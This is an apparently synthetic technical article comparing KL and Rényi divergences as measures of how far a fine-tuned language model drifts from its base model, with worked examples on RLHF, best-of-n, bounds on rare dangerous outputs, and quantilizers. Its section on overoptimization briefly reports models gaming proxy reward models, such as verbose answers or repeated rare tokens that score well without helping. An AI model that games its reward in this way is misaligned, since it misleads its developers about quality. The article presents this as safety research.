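# Rényi and exponential-moment divergences as measures of how far a fine-tuned language model has moved from its base model

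## How is the distance between a fine-tuned model and its base model usually measured?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that can already write text (the base model), usually to make it more helpful, safer or better at some task. This training changes the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs. Researchers measure the size of that change to keep it within bounds during training and to compare training methods. They usually report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs of the fine-tuned model, of the logarithm of the output's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the base model.

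### Likelihood ratios and the two directions of KL

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated such a distribution as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

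Here π0 denotes the base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning in question, and π denotes the fine-tuned model. Papers often call π0 the reference policy. It is seldom a raw pretrained model, because developers have usually already trained it on example answers. For a response y, the likelihood ratio is w(y) = π(y)/π0(y), and the log-ratio is L(y) = log w(y), measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

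Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model has only three possible responses.

| Response | π0 | π | w | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.154 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 | −0.668 |
| "Sydney." | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.303 |

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the mean of the last column, weighted by how often the fine-tuned model gives each response:

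KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π0(y)]

For the table this comes to 0.205 nats. The mean is never negative, although individual log-ratios can be, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the roles of the models gives a different quantity, KL(π0‖π), which averages log [π0(y)/π(y)] over the base model's responses and comes to 0.145 nats here. Because the two directions can differ, KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though practitioners often call it one.

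KL(π‖π0) is large when the fine-tuned model often produces responses that the base model rarely produced. In the table, "Sydney." contributes 0.230 nats, which is more than the total because the second response contributes a negative amount. KL(π0‖π) is large when the fine-tuned model rarely produces responses that the base model often produced. In that direction, the second response contributes 0.260 nats, and the tenfold rise in the probability of "Sydney." slightly lowers the sum. If fine-tuning removed "The capital is Canberra." altogether, KL(π0‖π) would be infinite while KL(π‖π0) would stay small. KL(π‖π0) would be infinite if π gave some probability to a response that π0 could never produce.

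In work on fine-tuning, "KL" almost always means KL(π‖π0). Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the reverse KL and explains that it is usually estimated by generating responses with the fine-tuned model, scoring them under both models, and averaging the differences in log-probability. He also reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π), measured only on prompts from the new task, tracked how much a model had forgotten of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96.

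### Fine-tuning against a reward

KL became the standard measure largely because it is part of the objective that developers train on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a numerical score r. Under the common Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(r2 − r1)), so only the difference in scores matters. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

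Maximising the score alone has a bad optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy for expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or shares it among the responses that tie for first place. A perfect reward function would not help, since the objective contains nothing that values variety. The standard remedy subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence:

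maximise E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

The coefficient β sets how much reward is deducted per nat of divergence from the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to optimal control theory of the 2000s, and notes that at β = 0 the objective does not depend on the base model. In practice, a trainer subtracts β times each response's log-ratio from that response's reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the deduction is applied at each token and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response.

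Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, included the KL term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where people judged only the style of a passage. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β automatically to hold KL near a target, 8 nats in one case.

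The penalised objective has an exact solution. Define

π\*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for log π0(y) and substituting into the KL term turns the objective into

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the optimum. It is the base model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Any response with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability under π\*. A large β keeps π\* close to the base model, while a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses.

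Taking logarithms gives L(y) = r(y)/β − log Z, so at the optimum the log-ratio is linear in the reward and the likelihood ratio is exponential in it. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies the likelihood ratio by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Real training only approximates π\*, but the formula shows how an objective that penalizes the average log-ratio can still have an optimum with very large ratios on particular responses. Rafailov and colleagues solve the same equation for the reward, which equals β L(y) plus a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio can therefore serve as the reward, and their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits it directly to the human comparisons without a separate reward model.

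### Best-of-n

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base model, scores each one, and returns the response with the highest score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that the procedure is in effect a policy, because it takes a prompt and returns a random response. It therefore has a KL divergence from the base model like any other policy, and the standard formula, which Stiennon and colleagues supplied, depends on n alone:

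KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. It grows so slowly with n that best-of-n stays close to the base model by this measure even when it keeps only one sample out of tens of thousands.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

A reward model is a stand-in for what people want. Training optimises its score, called the proxy reward. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. Overoptimization is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, from the RLHF Book, mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that trigger flaws in the reward model.

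Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how reward changes with KL. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and plotted both the proxy and gold rewards against KL.

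The gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell. With d for the square root of KL, and a and b for constants fitted to each method, the curves had simple forms:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached the peak at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which use no explicit reward model. It took win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

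These curves did much to establish KL as the horizontal axis for plotting the effects of fine-tuning. But in the same experiments, reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They also found that the KL penalty did not produce a higher gold reward at a given KL. It made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done, although they warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

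### Current practice

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL term against a reference model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a preset limit on divergence as the consensus method for avoiding overoptimization, and examines how large that limit should be. In the paper's mathematical model, the appropriate limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy reward, so ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

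Many recipes for training reasoning and tool use, however, have no KL penalty. The reward in this training often comes from a program that checks the answer, and such rewards are much harder to overoptimize than a learned reward model, according to Lambert in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. The developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large open-weight models, left the penalty out, as did the team behind TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax team, which includes Lambert, had tried a small penalty and found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

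Practitioners who drop the KL penalty still watch the KL curve during a run, Lambert notes, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A small value is harder to interpret. If a base model answers a prompt "yes" and "no" equally often, and fine-tuning raises "yes" to 70%, the KL divergence is 0.082 nats and no response has become more than 1.4 times as common. If a base model gives a dangerous response once in a million samples, and fine-tuning raises that to once in a hundred while all other responses become proportionally less common, the KL divergence is again 0.082 nats, but the dangerous response has become 10,000 times as common.

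Gao and colleagues similarly warned that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while keeping the KL small. Rényi divergences, which weight large likelihood ratios more heavily, would separate the two cases. Because KL is an average, it may hide other differences too, and a measure that reveals them may sometimes be worth using.

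## What are Rényi divergences and exponential moments of the likelihood ratio?

KL averages the log-ratio, and logarithms grow slowly, so a response sampled from the fine-tuned model that has become a million times as common adds only six times as much to the average as one that has become ten times as common. Rényi divergences are computed from the average of a power of the likelihood ratio, which gives large ratios far more weight. Their one parameter, the order α, sets the power. Alfréd Rényi introduced them as measures of information that satisfy almost the same axioms as KL. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) explains this origin and collects their main properties.

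### Two forms of one definition

For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is

D_α(π‖π0) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_π0[w^α]

The Rényi divergence of order α is computed by raising the likelihood ratio of each response to the power α, averaging over the base model's responses, taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1.

The fine-tuned model's responses give the same number. By definition π = π0·w, so π0·w^α = (π0·w)·w^(α−1) = π·w^(α−1). Summing over all responses gives E_π0[w^α] = E_π[w^(α−1)]. With s = α − 1 and w = exp(L), the definition becomes

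D_(1+s)(π‖π0) = (1/s) · log E_π[exp(sL)]

The mean inside the logarithm is an exponential moment of the log-ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives both forms before applying them to RLHF.

The two forms can disagree if π gives some probability to a response that π0 never produces. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example with two outcomes, where π0 always produces the first and π produces each half the time. The average over π0 gives the second outcome no weight and equals 2^(−α), while the average over π includes an infinite ratio with probability 1/2. By convention, the divergence in such cases is infinite.

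In the example about the capital of Australia, the exponential moment at order 2 is the mean of w under π, which is 0.7 × 1.17 + 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.92. Its logarithm is 0.652 nats. The wrong answer, "Sydney.", contributes just over half of the sum, although it makes up a tenth of the responses.

The exponential of a Rényi divergence is easier to picture than the divergence itself. From the second form, exp(D_(1+s)) = (E_π[w^s])^(1/s), which is the power mean of order s of the likelihood ratio w over the fine-tuned model's responses. It tends to the geometric mean, exp(KL), as s tends to 0, equals the ordinary average at s = 1, and tends to the maximum as s grows without limit. In the Australian example, these three values are 1.23, 1.92 and 10.

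Privacy researchers used these moments before they appeared in work on language models. Differential privacy is a framework for limiting how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. Its central quantity, the privacy loss, is the log-ratio of an output's probability with that person's record to its probability without it. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) describes a series of earlier papers that used higher-order moments to bound the tails of this log-ratio, and proposes a privacy definition based on the Rényi divergence. The same mathematics applies to fine-tuning, where the log-ratio compares an output's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the base model.

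### Orders 1, 2 and infinity

The formula is undefined at α = 1, where it would divide by zero. As α approaches 1 from below, D_α tends to KL, so the Rényi divergence of order 1 is defined as KL.

Order 2 leads to the chi-squared divergence, which is

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ (π − π0)²/π0 = E_π0[(w − 1)²]

The likelihood ratio always averages 1 over the base model's responses, because Σ π0·w = Σ π = 1. The chi-squared divergence is therefore the variance of w under the base model. Expanding the square gives χ² = E_π0[w²] − 1, and so

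D_2 = log(1 + χ²)

In the Australian example χ² is 0.919. Van Erven and Harremoës note that KL ≤ D_2 ≤ χ² for every pair of distributions. D_2 and χ² are almost equal for small changes, but χ² is far larger for large ones. For example, a D_2 of 20 nats corresponds to a χ² of about 485 million.

At the far end is the max-divergence, D_∞, the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. To see why the formula tends to this limit, let m be the largest ratio and let p be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the response that has it. The average of w^s is at most m^s, since no ratio exceeds m, and at least p·m^s, since that one response contributes this much. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

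log m − (1/s)·log(1/p) ≤ D_(1+s) ≤ log m

As s grows, the gap on the left closes, but more slowly for rarer responses. If an engineer compresses the fine-tuned model's responses with a code built for the base model, KL is the average number of extra nats per response, and D_∞ is the largest number of extra nats that any single response can need.

Van Erven and Harremoës also treat orders between 0 and 1. The divergence is the same in both directions only at order 1/2. Orders in this range give large likelihood ratios less weight than KL does, so work on rare outputs uses orders above 1.

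### Raising the order and grouping responses

For a fixed pair of models, D_α never falls as α rises. If 0 < s < t, then w^s = (w^t)^(s/t). Because s/t is below 1, the function x^(s/t) is concave, and Jensen's inequality gives E_π[w^s] ≤ (E_π[w^t])^(s/t). Taking logarithms and dividing by s yields D_(1+s) ≤ D_(1+t). A developer who keeps D_2 below some limit therefore keeps KL below it too, but a limit on KL implies no limit on D_2.

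Van Erven and Harremoës show that, wherever the divergences are finite, D_α is the same at every order α exactly when π is the base model conditioned on some event. Suppose a filter rejects the worst tenth of a base model's responses and resamples until one passes. Each remaining response becomes 1/0.9 times as likely, so all the log-ratios are equal and D_α is about 0.105 nats at every order.

Grouping responses together cannot increase a Rényi divergence. This follows from the data processing inequality, which applies whenever both models' outputs are processed in the same way, such as by replacing each response with a reward model's score. When two responses are grouped, their combined likelihood ratio is the average of their separate ratios, weighted by π0. Because x^α is convex for α above 1, the αth power of this average is at most the weighted average of the αth powers.

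If we care only whether the answer in the Australian example is right, we can merge the two correct responses. This lowers KL from 0.205 to 0.144 nats and D_2 from 0.652 to 0.598, and leaves D_∞ at 2.303. Most of the lost KL came from a change of phrasing, while the higher orders depended mainly on the response "Sydney." even before the merge.

KL is convex in the fine-tuned distribution, meaning that the divergence of a mixture of two models is at most the corresponding average of their divergences. Van Erven and Harremoës point out that D_α may not be convex in this way when α is above 1. This is due to the logarithm in D_α, since the exponential moment inside it is still convex, as is χ².

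### Near order 1, the variance of the log-ratio comes in

A Taylor expansion shows how the higher orders depart from KL. Let K(s) = log E_π[exp(sL)], which statisticians call the cumulant generating function of L. Then D_(1+s) = K(s)/s. Differentiating gives

K′(s) = E_π[L·exp(sL)] / E_π[exp(sL)]

At s = 0 this is the mean of L, which is KL. The second derivative at 0 is the variance of L under π, and the third is its third central moment, κ₃ = E_π[(L − KL)³], which measures skew. Since K(0) = 0,

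K(s) = s·KL + (s²/2)·Var(L) + (s³/6)·κ₃ + …

and dividing by s gives

D_(1+s) = KL + (s/2)·Var(L) + (s²/6)·κ₃ + …

The slope of D_α at α = 1 is therefore half the variance of the log-ratio. *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015) derives this result in the same way before extending it to quantum states. Just above order 1, a Rényi divergence is approximately KL plus (α − 1)/2 times the variance of the log-ratio. At higher orders, skew also matters, and a long right tail in L raises the divergence.

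K′(s) is the average log-ratio after reweighting the fine-tuned model's responses by w^s, which shifts weight towards the responses whose probability rose most. Since K(s) is the integral of K′ from 0 to s, D_(1+s) is, at every order, the mean of these averages as the exponent on w goes from 0 (no reweighting) to s.

### Two models with the same KL

Suppose two fine-tuned models, A and B, each change how often one kind of output appears and leave the relative frequencies of all other outputs unchanged.

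- **Model A** raises a very rare kind of output from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, or from one response in a billion to one in a thousand.
- **Model B** raises a common kind of output from 50% to 58%.

With q for the kind's original probability and p for its new one, Hou and Liu (2026), in *Recovery thresholds for hidden weighted sparse graphs*, give the formula for such two-outcome cases:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log[p^α·q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α·(1 − q)^(1−α)]

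The results, in nats, are as follows.

| Order | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0128 | 0.0129 |
| 1.1 | 0.0288 | 0.0141 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.0191 |
| 2 | 6.91 | 0.0253 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.0370 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 0.0922 |
| ∞ | 13.8 | 0.148 |

The KL divergences of models A and B from their base model differ by less than 1%, with B's slightly larger. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is more than 270 times as large for A as for B. The chi-squared divergence is about 1,000 for A and 0.026 for B.

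The rare output accounts for all of A's KL. It contributes 0.0138 nats, and the slight fall in the probability of everything else subtracts 0.0010. The contribution is small because the log-ratio of 13.8 is multiplied by a probability of one in a thousand, and an ordinary shift like B's easily adds up to as much. At order 2, the same probability is multiplied by the ratio itself, which is a million, instead of by the log-ratio.

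Most of the change in A's column happens around order 1.5. The exponential moment for A is close to 1 + 10⁻³·10^(6s), where the 1 comes from ordinary responses and the second term from the rare kind. The two terms are equal at s = 0.5, which corresponds to order 1.5. As s passes this point, most of the weight shifts from ordinary responses to the rare kind, and the reweighted average log-ratio jumps from near 0 to almost 13.8. D_2 is the mean of this average as s runs from 0 to 1. About half of that range lies beyond the jump, so D_2 is about half of 13.8.

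The variance of the log-ratio is 0.025 for model B and 0.191 for model A. For B, the first two terms of the expansion give D_2 as 0.0255, close to the true 0.0253. For A, they give 0.108, but the true value is 6.91. Adding skew and later terms does not fix the estimate for A, because its series converges only for s below about 0.55. The series for B converges for s up to nearly 10.

Hou and Liu face a related problem in studying how to recover a graph hidden among noisy edge weights. Their pair of distributions changes as the graph grows, so an expansion around order 1 for a fixed pair is not enough for their proofs. For two-outcome distributions, they show that D_α differs from KL by at most (α − 1)/2 times the square of the largest absolute log-ratio. At order 2, this bound is 0.015 nats for model B, where the true gap is 0.012. For model A it is 95 nats, so the bound is of little use once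 a single log-ratio is large.

"One kind of output" may cover thousands of different texts, in which case the figures in the table are lower bounds, by the data processing inequality. They are exact if every text in the group has the same likelihood ratio, and too low if a few texts account for most of the rise in the group's probability.

### When one number is enough

If the log-ratio has a Gaussian distribution over the fine-tuned model's responses, KL determines every other order. Let L have mean m and variance v under π. Since exp(−L) = π0/π, its average over π must equal 1. For a Gaussian variable that average is exp(−m + v/2), so v = 2m: the variance has to be exactly twice the KL divergence. The exponential moment is then

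log E_π[exp(sL)] = s·m + (s²/2)·2m = s(1 + s)·m

and dividing by s gives

D_α = α·KL

D_2 is twice KL and D_10 is ten times KL, so reporting them alongside KL adds no information.

This case arises when both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) works it out for the standard method of protecting a statistic, which is to add Gaussian noise. If one person's record can shift the statistic by Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the log-ratio is Gaussian with mean (Δ/σ)²/2 and variance (Δ/σ)², again twice the mean. A follow-up, *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds* (2016), turns this into a definition by requiring D_α to be at most ξ + ρα, a straight line in α, at every order above 1. Roughly, this means the log-ratio behaves like a Gaussian variable with mean ξ + ρ and variance 2ρ.

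For small, smooth changes, D_α is also α times KL to leading order, even when the log-ratio is not Gaussian. If a distribution depends on a parameter θ in a sufficiently regular way, a small step of size δ changes it by D_α ≈ (α/2)·J(θ)·δ², where J is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to θ. Van Erven and Harremoës give this for every finite positive order. Model B fits this approximation at low orders, with a D_2 of 1.97 times its KL and a D_3 of 2.88 times, whereas model A's D_2 is about 540 times its KL. By order 10, B's multiple is only 7.2, because no ratio in B exceeds 1.16 and D_α therefore cannot exceed log 1.16. A Gaussian log-ratio has no upper limit, so its D_∞ is infinite.

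Best-of-n has orders that are even closer together than in the Gaussian case. Let u be the fraction of base-model responses that score below a given response. If rewards vary continuously, choosing the best of n makes that response n·u^(n−1) times as likely, so no response becomes more than n times as common. Since u is uniform between 0 and 1 for base-model responses, averaging the power α of this ratio gives n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1), and hence

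D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives this expression as an upper bound that also covers rewards with ties. The corresponding bound for the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With n = 1,000 and continuous rewards, KL is 5.9 nats, D_2 is 6.2 and D_∞ is 6.9. A Gaussian log-ratio with the same KL would have a D_2 of 11.8.

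### When KL is small and D_2 is infinite

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such built-in cap on the likelihood ratio. At its optimum, the ratio is proportional to exp(r/β), so for a given β, its range depends on the range of the rewards.

Suppose the base model's rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, written Exp(1). The share of responses with a reward above t is then e^(−t): about 5% score above 3, and about one in 22,000 scores above 10. Take β = 2, so that the optimum reweights responses by exp(r/2). The rescaling constant is Z = E_π0[exp(r/2)] = 2, and

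w = exp(r/2)/2, L = r/2 − log 2

The ratio depends on a response only through its reward, so grouping responses by reward loses nothing, and it is enough to work with the distribution of rewards. After reweighting, rewards still follow an exponential distribution, but with mean 2. Therefore

KL = 2/2 − log 2 = 0.307 nats

This is a modest change by the usual standard, about what best-of-2 would give without ties (0.193 nats) plus a little more. For orders between 1 and 2, the exponential moment is 2^(−s)/(1 − s), so

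D_(1+s) = −log 2 − log(1 − s)/s

This is 0.69 nats at order 1.5, 1.87 at order 1.9 and 3.96 at order 1.99. At order 2 it is infinite, because the mean of w² over the base model is a quarter of the integral of e^r·e^(−r), and the two exponentials cancel to leave a constant. Rewards between 1,000 and 1,001 therefore contribute as much to the integral as rewards between 0 and 1, even though the base model would practically never produce rewards that high.

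A real language model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses. If its base model gives all of them nonzero probability, D_2 is finite, but its value can depend on responses that nobody will ever see. In the example, capping the reward at 20 affects only two base-model responses in a billion but lowers D_2 from infinity to 1.66 nats. With a cap of 100, D_2 is 3.23 nats. KL rounds to 0.307 nats under either cap. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that mutual information, a measure of dependence built from KL, can stay small even when rare, extreme events dominate.

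Whether the Rényi divergence of a given order α is finite depends on the penalty β as well as the rewards. With Exp(1) rewards, the mean of w^α over the base model involves the integral of exp(αr/β − r), which converges only if α is less than β. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowers KL to 0.095 nats and makes D_2 finite, at 0.288 nats, but D_α is still infinite for α of 3 and above.

Some pairs of distributions have a finite KL but an infinite D_α at every order α above 1. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of a π with density e^(−2|x|) and a standard normal π0. The KL is only 0.169 nats. But the tails of π shrink exponentially and those of π0 much faster, so the log-ratio grows like x²/2, no exponential moment of it is finite, and D_α is infinite even at order 1.001.

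## How common can a rare output become under a fixed divergence budget?

A divergence budget limits how far the fine-tuned model may move from its base model. If the base model produces some dangerous kind of output with probability q, a fixed budget sets a ceiling on p, the fine-tuned model's probability of producing it. The ceiling depends on q, the size of the budget and the order of the divergence. With a budget of 1 nat and q equal to one in a billion, the ceiling is lower than under KL by a factor of about a thousand for D_2 and about 20 million for D_∞.

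### The ceiling at orders above 1

Let S be the set of dangerous outputs, and let 1_S equal 1 for an output in S and 0 for any other. Then p = E_π0[w·1_S], because multiplying an output's base probability by its likelihood ratio gives its fine-tuned probability. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product of two non-negative quantities X and Y:

E[XY] ≤ (E[X^a])^(1/a) · (E[Y^b])^(1/b), whenever 1/a + 1/b = 1

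Take X = w, Y = 1_S, a = α and b = α/(α − 1). Raising 1_S to a power leaves it unchanged, so its average is still q, and

p ≤ (E_π0[w^α])^(1/α) · q^((α−1)/α)

The mean of w^α is exp((α − 1)·D_α) by the definition of the Rényi divergence. Substituting this gives the event bound:

p ≤ (q·exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α)

At order 2 the ceiling is the square root of q·exp(D_2), so an output that is 100 times rarer under the base model has a ceiling 10 times lower. As α grows, the exponent tends to 1 and the ceiling tends to q·exp(D_∞). This is the expected limit, because no output can become more than exp(D_∞) times as common. The bound holds for every set S at once, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which outputs are dangerous. The bound can also be nearly exact. Model A raised a one-in-a-billion output to one in a thousand, which is within 0.1% of the ceiling at order 2.

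*Rényi Differential Privacy* calls this inequality a "bad outcomes" guarantee and also gives a lower bound, which limits how rare a desirable output can become. If the divergence in the other direction, D_α(π0‖π), is at most ε, then p is at least exp(−ε)·q^(α/(α−1)). For a base model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a limit of 1 nat at order 2 guarantees only that the fine-tuned model refuses it at least 36% of the time.

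Near order 1 the event bound becomes useless, because the exponent tends to 0 and the ceiling tends to 1. The data processing inequality gives a sharper ceiling. Merging all outputs into "in S" and "not in S" cannot raise the divergence, so the two-outcome divergence between p and q must also fit the budget, and the largest p for which it does is the exact maximum. At order 2 this works out as

p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)(exp(D_2) − 1))

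For q = 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 1 nat, this gives an exact maximum of 4.1·10⁻⁵, while Hölder's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.2·10⁻⁵. The gap is much wider at order 1.1, where the exact maximum is 2.4% and Hölder's inequality gives 17%.

### What a KL budget allows

Merging the outputs in the same way gives a ceiling for KL:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL

The terms that involve only p add up to −h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a two-outcome event and never exceeds log 2. Dropping the small positive term −(1 − p) log(1 − q) and rearranging leaves

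p ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/q)

This ceiling depends on q only through its logarithm, so it only halves when q falls from one in a billion to one in a billion billion. The table below gives the ceilings for a budget of 1 nat. The KL row is exact, and the others come from the event bound, which overstates the true maximum by a factor of up to 1.9 at order 1.5 and about 1.3 at order 2.

| Measure limited to 1 nat | q = 10⁻³ | q = 10⁻⁶ | q = 10⁻⁹ |
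|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| D_1.5 | 14% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| D_2 | 5.2% | 0.16% | 5.2·10⁻⁵ |
| D_10 | 0.49% | 9.8·10⁻⁶ | 2.0·10⁻⁸ |
| D_∞ | 0.27% | 2.7·10⁻⁶ | 2.7·10⁻⁹ |

Even an output with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which the base model would never produce in practice, could reach 0.45% under a KL budget of 1 nat. With a budget of 10 nats, a one-in-a-billion output could reach at most 52% under KL, 0.47% under D_2 and 0.002% under D_∞.

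Conversely, suppose a developer wants to guarantee that an output with a probability of one in a billion under the base model stays below one in a million after fine-tuning. A limit of 6.9 nats on D_∞ would be enough. The limit on D_2 would have to be about a thousandth of a nat, and the limit on KL about six millionths of a nat, which would leave almost no room for fine-tuning.

These ceilings are worst cases. When a fine-tuned model has a KL of 1 nat, most of that divergence usually comes from changes in style and format. The probability of the dangerous output approaches the ceiling only if training rewards that output or something that comes with it.

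### Extreme quantiles

Forecasts of rare failures have the same weakness. A developer may test a model on a million inputs and then deploy it on billions, so the worst failures may not occur during testing. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) study forecasts that extrapolate from the highest risk scores in an evaluation set to the highest in deployment. They ask whether such a forecast must be nearly right if the evaluation and deployment distributions are close.

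Small KL and 1-Wasserstein distances do not guarantee that two distributions have similar one-in-N scores. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that for any positive limit on both measures and any gap G, there are two distributions within the limit whose one-in-N scores differ by at least G, provided N is large enough.

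The construction starts from evaluation scores that follow an Exp(1) distribution, so one input in N scores above log N. The deployment distribution mixes in, with weight 2/N, a copy of this distribution shifted up by log N + G. At least two inputs in N then score above log N + G, so the score that one input in N exceeds rises by at least G. But the KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the evaluation distribution is at most (3/N)·log(1 + 2e^G), and the Wasserstein distance is at most 2(log N + G)/N, so both vanish as N grows.

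With N = 1,000,000 and G = 10, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, while the KL divergence is about 0.00002 nats and D_2 is only 0.084 nats. Every D_α of finite order, including these two, would tend to 0 if N grew while G stayed at 10, because the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1 + 2e^G and outputs with large ratios become ever rarer. Only D_∞, at 10.7 nats, reflects the full gap at every N.

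At a fixed N, however, the finite orders bound the gap. Suppose the divergence limit is 0.001 nats and N is again a million. Under KL, the construction can raise the one-in-a-million score from 13.8 to about 515. The exact order-2 bound keeps it below 20.8, and the same limit on D_∞ lets it rise by only 0.001. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if every high score is at most ρ times as likely to be exceeded in deployment as in evaluation, then the one-in-N deployment score is at most the one-in-ρN evaluation score. A limit on D_∞ guarantees this condition with ρ = exp(D_∞).

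### Quantilizers

Several proposals build a cap on the largest ratio into the system. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers, which she offered as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a score. The announcement gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

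A quantilizer ranks the base model's possible actions by the proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/f times as likely, so D_α equals log(1/f) at every order, as with any filter on the base model's outputs. (If tied scores straddle the cut-off, sampling only some of the tied actions keeps the largest ratio at 1/f.)

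The cap also limits harm that the proxy reward does not measure. Let c(y) be the non-negative cost of that harm. Its average under the quantilizer is E_π0[w·c], which is at most 1/f times its average under the base model. If the base model would cause a market crash in one in a million decisions, a quantilizer with f = 1% would cause one in at most one in 10,000. A KL limit of the same size, log 100 (4.6 nats), would allow crashes in up to 38% of decisions.

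No policy that gives each action at most 1/f times its base probability earns a higher average proxy reward than a quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring actions this maximum until the probabilities sum to 1. Best-of-n gives each action at most n times its base probability and spreads its probability a little more widely.

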